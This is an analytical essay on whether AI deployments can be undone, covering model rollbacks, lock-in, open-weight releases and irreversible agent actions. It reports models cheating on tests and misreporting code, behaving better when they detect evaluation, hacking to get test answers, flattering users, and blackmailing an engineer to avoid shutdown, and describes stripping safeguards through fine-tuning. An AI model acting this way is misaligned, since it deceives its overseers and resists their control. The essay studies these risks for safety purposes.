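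*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports tests of Claude Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts. The model cheated about 10% of the time on average, and almost never in most of the environments. Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model, cheated about 30% of the time. At first peralice thought the grader had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2 in the few cases where it reported cheating, because the model's descriptions of its work sounded honest. But peralice then found that the model had misreported numbers in its code in ways that changed what its solution did.

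Fable 5.2 often cheated in one environment, but its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when one sentence was added: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The same sentence barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop is large. It suggests that Fable 5.2 can recognise what the testers would object to and avoid it. The model may behave better when there are signs that it is being watched, or, more innocently, the sentence may have made clear that conduct was part of the task, and the model complied.

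Anthropic has found signs of the same ability in Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to the system card, as discussed in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), researchers used tools that read a model's internal activity during simulated scenarios. In 43% of the transcripts, they found evidence that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, it is hard to know how well a good score on these audits predicts behaviour in ordinary use.

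A low rate of cheating is also weak evidence of how bad the worst case is. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that the attack on Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei came from OpenAI models seeking the answers to a test of their hacking abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. That rating is compatible with a 30% cheating rate on outside tests, because most cheating on coding tasks harms nobody beyond the person who wanted the code.

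### Why the rates can't be combined

Claude models alone have "exploit rates" ranging from zero to 57% in these studies. Averaging these rates or reading them as a trend would be a mistake.

| Test | Could the model succeed honestly? | What counts as one case | A Claude result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman, standard tasks | Yes | One task step, or one chain of steps | Sonnet 4.5: 0% |
| Roth and colleagues | Usually, but some games are hard to win | Three games in a row | Sonnet 4.6: 9.5% |
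| Anthropic, coding tasks | No | One task | Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| peralice | Varies | One attempt | Opus 5.5: about 30% |

The impossible tasks measure what a model does when the alternative is admitting failure, while Thaman's tasks measure whether it takes a shortcut it doesn't need, so a model could easily do well on one set and badly on the other.

The cheating rate also depends on whether it is measured per game or per session. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of single games. If each game is independent, it will cheat at least once in 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of three-game sessions. But if it cheats in either all three games of a session or none, the rate per session stays at 10%. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how the cases cluster, and Roth and colleagues found that they cluster strongly.

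Ulurmak and Kurban faced the same problem throughout their survey. They calculated no pooled effects and avoided numerical comparisons between papers whose methods measured different quantities. The comparisons worth trusting are those within a single test, such as V3 against R1-Zero, or the same model with and without a warning.

### What would settle the dispute

The most direct experiment would measure understanding and behaviour on the same tasks. Researchers could give a model 100 tasks that have shortcuts, and separately ask a fresh copy whether the user would accept each shortcut. Suppose the model takes 20 of them. If the copy predicts that the user would object to 18 of those, the model has the relevant knowledge but isn't acting on it, as Barnett's critics would expect. If the copy predicts objections to only 2, most of the problem is ignorance of what people want, and better descriptions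 should fix it. The studies above come close when they add a prohibition, but a prohibition changes the task as well as revealing what the model already knew.

To find out where the behaviour comes from, a developer would need to train copies of one model that differ in only one respect, such as whether their automatically scored tasks contain exploitable flaws. If only the copies trained on flawed tasks exploited faulty goals, better scoring would be the remedy. If the other copies did so too, the gap between the training objective and what the model learns to pursue would be a problem even when the scoring is sound.

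Both sides could also commit to predictions about one test, repeated on each new model. Barnett's view implies that models should exploit faulty goals less and less as they get better at working out what people intend, even on tasks hard enough to make cheating attractive. His critics should expect the exploitation to persist or become harder to detect. If the test could miss subtle exploits, a falling rate would fit both predictions. The test would therefore need planted exploits that a program can detect with certainty, in work that the model can't distinguish from its ordinary use. The tasks would also have to get harder as models improve, because a model that can easily solve a task honestly has little reason to cheat.

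## Which deployments can be undone

If models still sometimes exploit faulty goals, it matters a lot whether anyone can repair the results. A developer can often restore an earlier model within a day or so. This gets harder once people depend on the newer model, and it no longer solves the problem once outsiders have their own copies. It also doesn't undo anything the newer model has already done.

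### Rolling back a model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The fault came from the reward signals. To train an update, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs data probably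 increased the sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 8 and a flattering answer 6, while user approval scores them 5 and 9. If approval counts for a share w of the total, the frank answer scores 8 − 3w and the flattering one 6 + 3w, so the flattering answer scores higher once w is more than a third. A change that raises w from zero to 0.2 leaves the frank answer ahead. A second change of the same size would also be harmless alone, but the two together raise w to 0.4, and training starts to reward flattery.

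OpenAI's standard evaluations before the launch looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up data, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and launched it.

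The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The faulty version was in use for about five days, and OpenAI took about two days to remove it after recognising the fault.

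In this case the goal was faulty and the reversal worked, but the conditions were favourable. OpenAI still had the old version and controlled the computers that ran the new one, and the fault was obvious enough for people to notice over a weekend. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week. The rollback did not help any of them who had already quit a job or picked a fight because the model encouraged it.

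Ending access to a hosted model can also be fast but imprecise. In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

A rollback also requires access to the old version. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes how OpenAI let other companies build products on the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT was using in March 2025. OpenAI offered it as chatgpt-4o-latest, without a fixed copy, and removed it in February 2026. The newest fixed copy of GPT-4o still on offer dates from November 2024. OpenAI may well have kept the later model, but companies that tuned their products to it can't return to it.

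### Withdrawing a model people have got used to

On 6 and 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours. On 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o while the company watched how much they used it (post reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts that carried the protesters' hashtag in the first nine days. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work. Some of these users had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and built their routines around them. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment, and 6% expressed both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what these protesters cared about but not how many users felt the same way.

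OpenAI had the same technical ability to withdraw a model in August as in April, but the April rollback lasted, while the August withdrawal was partly reversed within days. One difference is that the flattering update had been out for less than a week, while GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, by Wu's count. Another is that the April rollback restored a version people were used to, whereas the August withdrawal removed one.

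The flattery and the attachment may also be related. Wu notes that OpenAI presented GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o partly because it reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". If training on users' approval makes a model warmer and more agreeable, some users will grow fond of it and oppose its removal. A fault that people enjoy could then be harder to remove than one they hate, even if the first does more harm.

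OpenAI did retire GPT-4o six months later. In January, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It had used the complaints to make later models warmer and easier to customise. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February, about two weeks after the notice (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Some users still wanted it. If ChatGPT had the 500 million users that OpenAI reported in 2025, 0.1% would be half a million people, and Wu collected 61,846 posts under the protest hashtag from August to the end of March. But by then most users had an alternative they accepted, unlike in August.

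### How a small lead becomes permanent

Most of GPT-4o's defenders depended on it because of their own habits. Dependence can be stronger when each new user makes a technology more useful to the next. Brian Arthur, an economist then at Stanford, built a simple model of this in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time in random order, choose one of the two and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B.

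Suppose people gain 2 from having the technology they prefer, plus 1 for each earlier adopter of whichever they choose. If A has five adopters and B has two, someone who prefers B gets 5 from A and only 2 + 2 = 4 from B, so they choose A. If A led by only two, the choices would be equally good for that person, and we assume they would then choose B. Once either technology leads by three, every later adopter therefore chooses it, and its lead can only grow.

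The contest ends when one technology leads by three, which takes nine adoptions on average. The first adopter gives one technology a lead of one. There is then a one-in-four chance that the next two adopters both prefer the leader, which brings its lead to three. Otherwise one technology or the other is again ahead by one, and the next pair of adopters has the same one-in-four chance of ending the contest. On average it takes four pairs, so the total is 1 + 4 × 2 = 9. In a quarter of cases the contest ends after three adoptions.

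The two technologies are equally likely to win, and the winner isn't necessarily the better one. Reversing the result gets more expensive with every adopter, because persuading newcomers to choose the losing technology takes a larger subsidy.

| A's lead | Subsidy to win newcomers who prefer B | Subsidy to win all newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 1 | More than 5 |
| 10 | More than 8 | More than 12 |
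| 100 | More than 98 | More than 102 |

Arthur concludes that small subsidies to the losing technology have no effect, while large ones can drive out the winner. This is a simple mechanism for the Collingridge dilemma, since by the time anyone learns that the winning technology was a mistake, the subsidy that would have worked early on is far too small.

The model can also produce a result that is worse for everyone. Puffert's *Path Dependence* describes a later version in which all adopters have the same preferences. A is worth 10 at the start and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B is worth 4 and gains 3. Each newcomer compares their current values and chooses A. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 with as many adopters. An AI system that is easy to install could beat a safer one in the same way, if the safer one becomes convenient only after many organisations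 have used it.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that real people can look ahead. If B's owner knows B will be better in the end, they can sell it at a loss to early customers and make the money back later. AI models have owners who could do this. Puffert replied that early adopters and suppliers often can't tell which technology will turn out better. This seems especially true of AI. An owner would also promote the system that earns the most, which may not be the safest or the easiest to withdraw.

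Lock-in may also do less harm than people think. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies in which the Dvorak keyboard is at most 2% to 6% more efficient than QWERTY, the usual example of lock-in. Arthur notes that two competing technologies can both survive if the benefits of further adoption level off. In his model, adopters also never switch, whereas someone who uses a chatbot for recipes can easily try another. The model better fits a hospital group that has connected its records, staff training and suppliers to one AI system.

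### Momentum and the withdrawal of CFCs

The historian Thomas Hughes described a broader kind of resistance that he called technological momentum. Hirsh and Sovacool's *Technological Systems and Momentum Change* quotes a definition of it as a "mass of technological, organizational and attitudinal components" that tends to keep its direction. Momentum comes from the people and institutions that have invested in a system, and Hughes didn't think that technology has a will of its own.

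His main case was electricity. American power companies built ever larger plants, and between 1892 and 1970 the household price of electricity fell from 544 cents per kilowatt-hour to 10, in 2004 money. Equipment makers and banks profited from this growth, and universities designed degrees to supply the engineers. Even regulators added to the momentum, because they protected the companies from competition and practically guaranteed their income. A regulator may likewise be unable to withdraw AI later, since an agency that has overseen an industry for years may depend on its success.

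The momentum eventually changed. Large plants stopped getting more efficient in the 1960s, and the energy crisis of 1973 pushed up prices. In 1978 Congress passed an energy law with an obscure section that encouraged small plants that used their waste heat. These plants proved able to compete, and lawmakers began to doubt that electricity had to be a monopoly. Hughes thought such changes took "a confluence of contingency, catastrophe and conversion", and the American case had some of each. The change also took decades, and Congress hadn't intended most of it. AI is still improving quickly, so its users have much less reason to look for alternatives than customers with rising electricity bills did.

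Governments have sometimes withdrawn an established technology. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators in the 1930s and later used them in spray cans and air conditioners. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later tightened the limits. Rich countries had stopped nearly all production by 1996, and developing countries followed by 2010.

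Several things made this possible. A fairly small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate. Those companies could develop and sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Scientists could also measure the damage. Perhaps most importantly, hardly anyone had to give up what they used CFCs for, because products such as refrigerators could work with other gases.

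The last point suggests that withdrawing an AI model is more realistic when another can do the same work. Such a replacement is like changing the gas in refrigerators, and OpenAI managed it with the hosted model GPT-4o once people accepted the replacement. An industry that has reorganised around AI would find it harder to work without it, much as people would find it hard to do without refrigerators.

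Even the successful phase-out of CFCs left problems behind. Some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for about a century, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover only around the 2060s. One group of substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Developers can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, just as nobody could collect the CFCs already in the air when chemical companies stopped making them. CFCs slowly break down, though, while digital files can be copied forever. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls these releases irreversible because people can change the weights and pass them on without the developer knowing.

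OpenAI has released models both ways. In August 2025, the month it withdrew and restored GPT-4o, it also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. If that model had had the flattery problem, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it couldn't have replaced the copies they already had. In OpenAI's pre-release tests of practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risks, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best hosted model.

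Some restrictions are still possible after a release. The developer can keep its next model private. Websites can take down the files, which makes them harder to find. The largest models need expensive computers, so cloud companies can refuse to run them for suspicious customers. Laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which makes it harder to act on dangerous instructions from any source. Khawam argues that even export controls can help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. These measures limit what people can do with a copy, or how easily they can get one, but they don't recall the copies people already have. Legal powers to order a recall don't solve this problem, because the developer no longer has those copies.

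A published model may also become relatively less dangerous as defences improve and newer models overtake it. This is somewhat reassuring for software attacks, because defenders can patch the flaws an old model can find, but less so if users keep improving the model with further training and better tools.

Irreversibility also has an advantage for users. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, nobody could have taken it away from the people who had built their work around it. A developer that can correct a model can also remove it, so a user who doesn't trust the developer may reasonably prefer a model that no one can recall.

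### Safeguards that survive modification

Even when developers can't recall a model, users can remove most of its safeguards. A hosted model can refuse dangerous requests, and the developer can add a separate filter to block those the model fails to refuse. Someone who downloads a model can run it without the filter. The refusals are part of the model, but further training, called fine-tuning, can remove them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, though it adds that many users won't have the skill or motive to do so.

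Researchers have therefore looked for protection that lasts through fine-tuning. One approach is unlearning, extra training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that unlearning has tended to hide knowledge instead of removing it. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some of the best methods. Those examples couldn't have taught the model the missing facts, so the model must still have contained them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports slightly better results for methods designed to resist tampering, but finds that even the leading ones withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights.

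Leaving dangerous material out of a model's initial training data works better than adding safeguards later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes an experiment in which researchers filtered out text about biological hazards. This made the model more than ten times as resistant to learning the dangerous abilities through fine-tuning as safeguards added after training did. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* also found filtering more robust, but judged the safeguards for open-weight models immature overall.

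A tenfold improvement helps, but how much depends on the attacker. If restoring the knowledge used to take 300 steps and now takes 3,000, many people who would have tried it will give up. A determined group may not, and only one group has to succeed, because it can publish the altered weights for everyone else. Attackers can also keep improving their methods for years, while the safeguard in a published model stays the same.

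Filtering has other limits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that users can bring unlearned knowledge back by putting it in the prompt, if the model is good at learning from prompts. This should work against filtering too, at least for someone who can find the documents. Filtering also suits knowledge that is fairly separate from everything else, such as how to grow a particular virus. It would probably be much harder to remove the ability to find flaws in software without making the model a worse programmer.

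Other methods try to make removing a safeguard about as much work as training a new model, or to set mathematical limits on what a model can do, though researchers haven't yet demonstrated such limits on a frontier model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts safeguards into five stages: choosing the training data, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. A developer that hosts its model can often make up for a mistake in the first three stages during the last two, but one that releases the weights mostly can't. Before releasing them, it therefore has to test what the model could do after an attacker has fine-tuned it. Passing such a test shows only that the model is safe against the attacks the testers tried.

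### Actions an agent can't take back

A developer can switch off a hosted agent in a moment, but by then the agent may have sent an email, deleted a database or paid a bill. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated in advance how easily someone could undo the effects of 536 tools available to AI agents. Agents can use these tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software.

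They set three requirements for exact restoration:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever took the action can put that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

An email that an agent moves to the trash folder meets all three requirements until the folder is emptied. An email it sends to a customer fails the third, even if the sender's copy is easy to delete. The result that OpenAI's long-running model posted on a public site also fails the third if anyone saw it before it was taken down. A log of every action can help meet the first requirement but not the other two.

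Waghmare and Sufi sorted the tools into five classes with the help of AI. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150, rating 148 and leaving two undecided.

| Class | What recovery takes | All 536 tools, draft rating | Sample of 150, draft rating | Sample, Sufi's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside | 333 (62.1%) | 34 | 29 |
| R1 | Putting back the recorded state | 31 (5.8%) | 31 | 2 |
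| R2 | A further action at a limited, known cost | 18 (3.4%) | 18 | 26 |
| R3 | Help from a person or outside process, or unlimited effort | 39 (7.3%) | 33 | 26 |
| R4 | Nothing can reverse it or make up for it | 115 (21.5%) | 34 | 65 |

The least reversible class contains 21.5% of all the tools, and 57% of those that change anything. But these figures come from draft ratings, and Sufi's ratings matched the draft for only 75 of the 148 tools in the sample. Sufi rated 67 tools as harder to reverse than in the draft and 6 as easier. The sample included all 31 tools rated restorable in the draft, but Sufi put only two tools in that class.

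The sample deliberately included more of the middle classes, so this doesn't mean that half the ratings in the whole registry are wrong. Sufi's ratings also aren't an independent check, since he is a coauthor and approved most of them in batches after an AI had proposed them. The disagreements were often about whether outsiders might notice a change and who could repair it, which depend on the particular workplace and can't be determined from a tool's name. The 21.5% is best treated as a rough first estimate, and it is too low if Sufi's stricter reading is right.

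*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes a sent email as "compensable" because the sender can follow it with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi class any intended message to outsiders as irreversible. A correction is probably enough if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but it helps very little if the email contained someone's medical records. Any single rating for "send email" will be too strict for the first case or too lenient for the second.

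### When undoing an action destroys later work

An undo command can also do damage. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file and then simulated a colleague editing it. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but erased the colleague's work every time. A method that merged the versions kept the colleague's work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs. If they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. They found the same problem in a database, where deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added.

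This is a very small example of the problem of dependence. Once other people build on a change, undoing it disrupts their work too, and the disruption grows the longer the change stays in place.

An agent could avoid some of these problems by asking for permission before any action in the last three classes. Waghmare and Sufi applied this rule, with extra checks for leaks of private data, to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent would have asked first in all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. A simpler rule of asking before any change would have caught 18. Catching the other 11 required treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, which is reasonable, but it means the result depends heavily on how they set up the rule.

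The drawback is that permission requests would be frequent. Of 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without one. Requests let an operator intervene only if the operator reads them, and people who get several a day may start to approve them without reading. The replay can't measure how often that would happen.

Zhai and colleagues write that an agent's "flexibility is bounded by its reversibility", and that no amount of intelligence lets it unsend a message. They suggest changing its tools, for example by adding a cancel function to a booking system, and leaving irreversible steps until last. Suppose an agent takes 12 steps to organise a conference, and only sending the invitations is irreversible. If its user changes the date after step 6, this causes little trouble if the invitations are due to go out at step 12, but a lot if they went out at step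 2.

They also tested a method for handling such changes of mind in simulated tasks. The agent goes back to the first action that conflicts with the new instructions, undoes or compensates for what it can from there, and keeps everything before that action. The results were about as good as those from starting over, and the agent discarded 14.6 times less finished work. But the method can't fully satisfy the new instructions if the conflicting action was irreversible.

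### Deployment steps compared

The times below start when someone has noticed a fault and decided to act, and noticing can take much longer than the repair.

| Step | Who can undo it | At what cost | How long it takes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own staff start using a model | The developer | Low | Probably hours | Anything its agents did outside the company |
| A developer updates a hosted model | The developer, if it kept the old version | Low | About a day for GPT-4o | Advice that people have already acted on |
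| People use a hosted model for a year or more | The developer | Lost routines and attachments, and protests | About six months for GPT-4o, counting the failed first attempt | Work that people built around the old model |
| An industry reorganises around AI | Many organisations, probably with government help | High, and rising with each adopter | Years or decades | Skills, equipment and rules that fit the old system |
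| A developer publishes a model's weights | Nobody | No payment could recall every copy | Never | Every copy, including altered ones |
| An agent edits a private file that has a backup | The user | Low, unless someone has edited the file since | Minutes | Usually nothing |
| An agent sends a message or posts in public | Nobody, though the sender can correct it | From an apology to serious harm | Never fully | Whatever the readers learned or did |

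## Whether lessons arrive in time and carry over to stronger systems

Being able to undo a deployment helps only if someone learns in time that it should be undone. Supporters of gradual release expect people to learn this from use, while supporters of waiting hope that research will show it first. Both usually make the separate assumption that what developers learn from today's systems will also hold for stronger ones, and the case for either approach depends heavily on it.

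### Learning from use or from waiting

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) compares the two ways of learning in a simple economic model. Society decides how widely to use AI in each of two periods, from nowhere (0) to everywhere (1). Using it everywhere brings a benefit b per period. With probability μ the technology is harmful, in which case it also does damage d, which is larger than b. If society uses a harmful AI at rate x in the first period, it discovers the harm with probability x, so it learns nothing if it doesn't use the AI at all.

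The two-period example from the section on waiting fits this model with b = 10, d = 40 and μ = 0.2, so a harmful system loses 30 on balance. A society that could learn nothing should use AI only if μ is below b/d, or 25%. If it learns from use and can withdraw AI freely, it should use AI everywhere as long as

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

where δ is the weight it gives to the second period. The first two terms are the expected result of the first period, and the last is the benefit of continuing if AI turns out to be safe. With δ = 1 the condition holds up to a μ of 40%. At 30%, for example, society expects to lose 2 in the first period and gain 7 in the second. It should use AI even though it expects a short-term loss, because a period of use shows whether to continue.

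Suppose instead that nobody can withdraw AI from anywhere that has adopted it. Using it everywhere at once is then worth 4 in the original example. Using it in two thirds of society at first is worth about 4.7, because the harm would probably come to light in time to spare the remaining third. An optimistic society, meaning one that expects more good than harm from AI, therefore has a reason to hold back a little. A pessimistic one may still have a reason to use AI in a little under half of society, but only if μ is between 25% and about 29%. (Two formulas in the 2024 draft give higher limits, 67% instead of 40% and 33% instead of 29%, apparently through slips in the algebra.)

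Acemoglu and Lensman, whose model favours delay, assume a fixed rate of learning. Gans assumes that the rate depends on how much the technology is used, and this separates the two models. He calls their assumption "lab learning" because it would hold if laboratories could find the harms by themselves. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes the best level of use in the first period.

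| How society learns | If it can withdraw AI | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| From use | More use | Less if optimistic, sometimes more if pessimistic |
| From time and research alone | No change | Less if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratories do well at studying processes that work the same way outside, as with most drugs, but badly when the harm depends on how people respond. A laboratory could find out that a chatbot writes passable school essays, but not whether students will lose interest in learning or get better teaching from it over the following years. By this reasoning, laboratories should be fairly good at testing whether a model can break into computers, but poor at predicting how it will affect friendships.

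The model also assumes that twice as much use makes society twice as likely to find the harm, though society will often learn the most from the first users. Gans's own advice fits this pattern better than his model does. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommended small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reach a similar policy by a different argument. Their regulator first chooses between immediate release and a restricted trial. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it.

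Learning from use also matters less if society is good at limiting damage. In the example with free withdrawal, learning is worth 0.2 × 30 = 6. If better defences cut d from 40 to 20, learning is worth only 0.2 × 10 = 2.

Both economic models hold the technology's nature fixed between periods. In Gans's model, society knows after a full period of harmless use that AI is permanently safe. In practice, developers will have replaced the system by then. Suppose that, with probability c, a clean record also establishes that the next system is safe, and that otherwise the next system still has a 20% chance of being harmful. Using it is then worth 10 − 40 × 0.2 × (1 − c), which is 10 if c is one and 2 if c is zero. If the next system could do ten times as much damage for the same benefit, using it would be worthwhile only if c were above 87.5%.

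### The argument that there is only one try

Yudkowsky thinks c will be very low at the step that matters most. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares later restated the argument. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces their distinction between Before, when an AI can't yet kill its makers or resist correction, and After, when it can. Developers must do all their testing Before, and the results must carry over to After.

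A weaker system's failed attempt to seize power wouldn't remove the gap. According to the review, an AI with a 10% chance of success might try anyway because it expects stronger AIs to replace it. Its failure would give people a warning, but they would still have no experience of an AI with a 95% chance of success.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), makes the case with examples from engineering and war. In 1982 NASA sent new software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the engineers lost the link they had built for correcting mistakes from Earth, and NASA never regained contact.

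His second spacecraft, Mars Observer, went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked into its pipes over 11 months of weightlessness and exploded. NASA knew the relevant physics very well and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but it couldn't reproduce those 11 months on the ground. France had experience to draw on when it built the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts that would have worked well in the First World War. French generals expected a German army to need at least three days to cross the Ardennes forest, and probably a week. The Germans crossed faster than expected, and France fell before it could use the lesson.

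These cases show that testing and experience can fail even serious people, but they don't show how often. Viking 1 was also a first attempt, and it worked on Mars for six years before the update that ended its mission.

The argument is stronger when it rests on a difference between rockets and reasoning systems. A rocket valve behaves the same way whether or not its failure would hurt anyone. But a capable AI that reasons correctly will know during a safe test that it couldn't win a conflict with its makers, and it may behave well for that reason. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

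### What weaker systems can teach

Paul Christiano, who developed the method of training language models on human ratings, accepts that there is a first critical try. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment beforehand. He expects developers to keep training systems as their intelligence gradually rises, so no method has to work across a sudden jump in intelligence. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities until it was ready to strike, because training favours systems that do impressive things and would select against one that held back. Before any AI can overpower people, other AIs should be able to do something slightly less alarming and to help with alignment research. Researchers can also study deception in weaker systems before it becomes dangerous.

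Christiano conceded, though, that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures won't force them to solve it. He thought this made the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for science.

In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky denies ever having said that weaker systems teach nothing, and argues that the question is whether they teach enough. This answers the charge of exaggeration, but the dispute is now about how much they teach, and the essay gives no way to measure that. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, made this complaint in the comments on the essay. Marks thinks that each level of capability brings some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, that work with weaker systems can substantially reduce that probability, and that the process ends after a limited number of levels.

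Suppose there are five such levels with a 10% risk at each. The total risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If preparation halves the risk at every level, the total falls to about 23%. Yudkowsky would put most of the risk at a single level, where preparation with weaker systems helps least. Christiano's argument about gradual training doesn't fully answer that, because even if an AI's ability grows smoothly, its situation can change abruptly when it becomes able to resist correction successfully.

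Christiano believes that lessons carry over to stronger systems but fears that there won't be time to learn them. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance, without a slowdown, of a superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government within a year. Christiano expects better grading and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

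### Whether alignment training has carried over so far

Anthropic's Claude 4 models are a case where safety training didn't carry over. The company tested them in invented dilemmas, such as one where an AI can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to the company's summary quoted in a discussion of *Teaching Claude Why*. The full *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to a gap in the safety training. Almost all of it consisted of ordinary chats, which had been enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but not once the models could use tools and act by themselves.

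They then tried several remedies on the older Claude Sonnet 4.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour on three such tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
| A set of those examples nearly three times as large | About 1% |
| A much smaller set in which the AI advises users on *their* ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

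The last result is the most interesting because giving advice is quite different from acting under temptation. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test result without a matching improvement elsewhere, so it mostly made the fault harder to detect. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In later runs, the benefit of such documents persisted through further reinforcement learning.

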